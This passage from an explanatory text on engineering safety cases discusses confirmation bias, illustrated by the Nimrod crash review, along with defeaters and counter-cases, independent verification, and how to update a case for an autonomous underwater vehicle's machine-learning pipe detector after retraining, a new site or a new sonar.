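People who write a safety case usually want the vehicle approved, and may look only for evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

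SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers, acknowledges the criticism. A case often starts with claims that have no evidence yet, and the guidance warns that these can become self-fulfilling if the team plans only tests likely to support them. It recommends looking for counter-evidence and including arguments against the claims in the case itself. Bloomfield and colleagues include such arguments, called defeaters. They held two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for weaknesses in their templates. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an attempt to prove the claim false.

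These replies are persuasive only if the defeaters come from someone with no stake in approval. A team that writes its own will tend to choose ones it can answer. In the pipeline example, the decisive step was to test the detector on new pipe, but a developer facing a deadline might only have argued that the old images were representative. The approver could require that a separate group choose the verification sites, and agree in advance how many errors would refute the claim.

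There is also no established way to calculate how much confidence should remain after the team has answered the known doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect most teams to rely on judgement. An approver should therefore be wary of a single confidence figure for a whole safety case. The 95 percent figure in the branch above accounts only for random variation in the sample of approaches.

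### Updating the case

A safety case describes one version of a vehicle in one operating domain, and both will change. SCSC advises keeping the case up to date with changes in design, use, context and knowledge. Wei and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally written safety cases by hand and that reviews are long and complicated, which makes frequent updates difficult. They store the case as a model linked to the design and the evidence, so engineers can trace which claims a change affects.

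| Change | What may still hold | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained | Operating domain, hazards, limits on the detector | AMLAS stages 3 to 6, then trials of the vehicle |
| New site, same software | Record of how the detector was trained | SACE from stage 1; verification on data from the new site |
| New sonar | Most of the operating domain | Data, detection range, alarm distances, shared failures |

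After retraining, the team can replay the 748 recorded approaches through the new version, but it also needs to record new ones, especially in the conditions that prompted the retraining. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a team must show that it chose an adequate change, implemented it properly and deployed it correctly. If a technician loads last month's network onto the AUV, the new evidence does not apply to the software on board.

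A new operating area can invalidate more of the case than a new network does. If the operator moves the AUV to a harbour where divers work, hitting a diver is a new hazard, and the operator has to revise the safe operating concept and the requirements. If the detector has no class for divers, its record on pipes is no evidence that it can detect them. The operator can add divers to the training data and repeat every AMLAS stage, or keep divers out of the water during missions, as mine operators keep people out of their operating zones. The second option is quicker, but the safety case then has to show that the harbour can enforce the rule.

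The safety case may also need revision when the vehicle has not changed. If the AUV's logs show visibility below five metres on a tenth of its approaches, the description of its operating domain is wrong, even if the AUV has never come too close to a pipe. The operator should then keep it out of murky water, or pause its missions, until the team has safety evidence covering the conditions the AUV meets.
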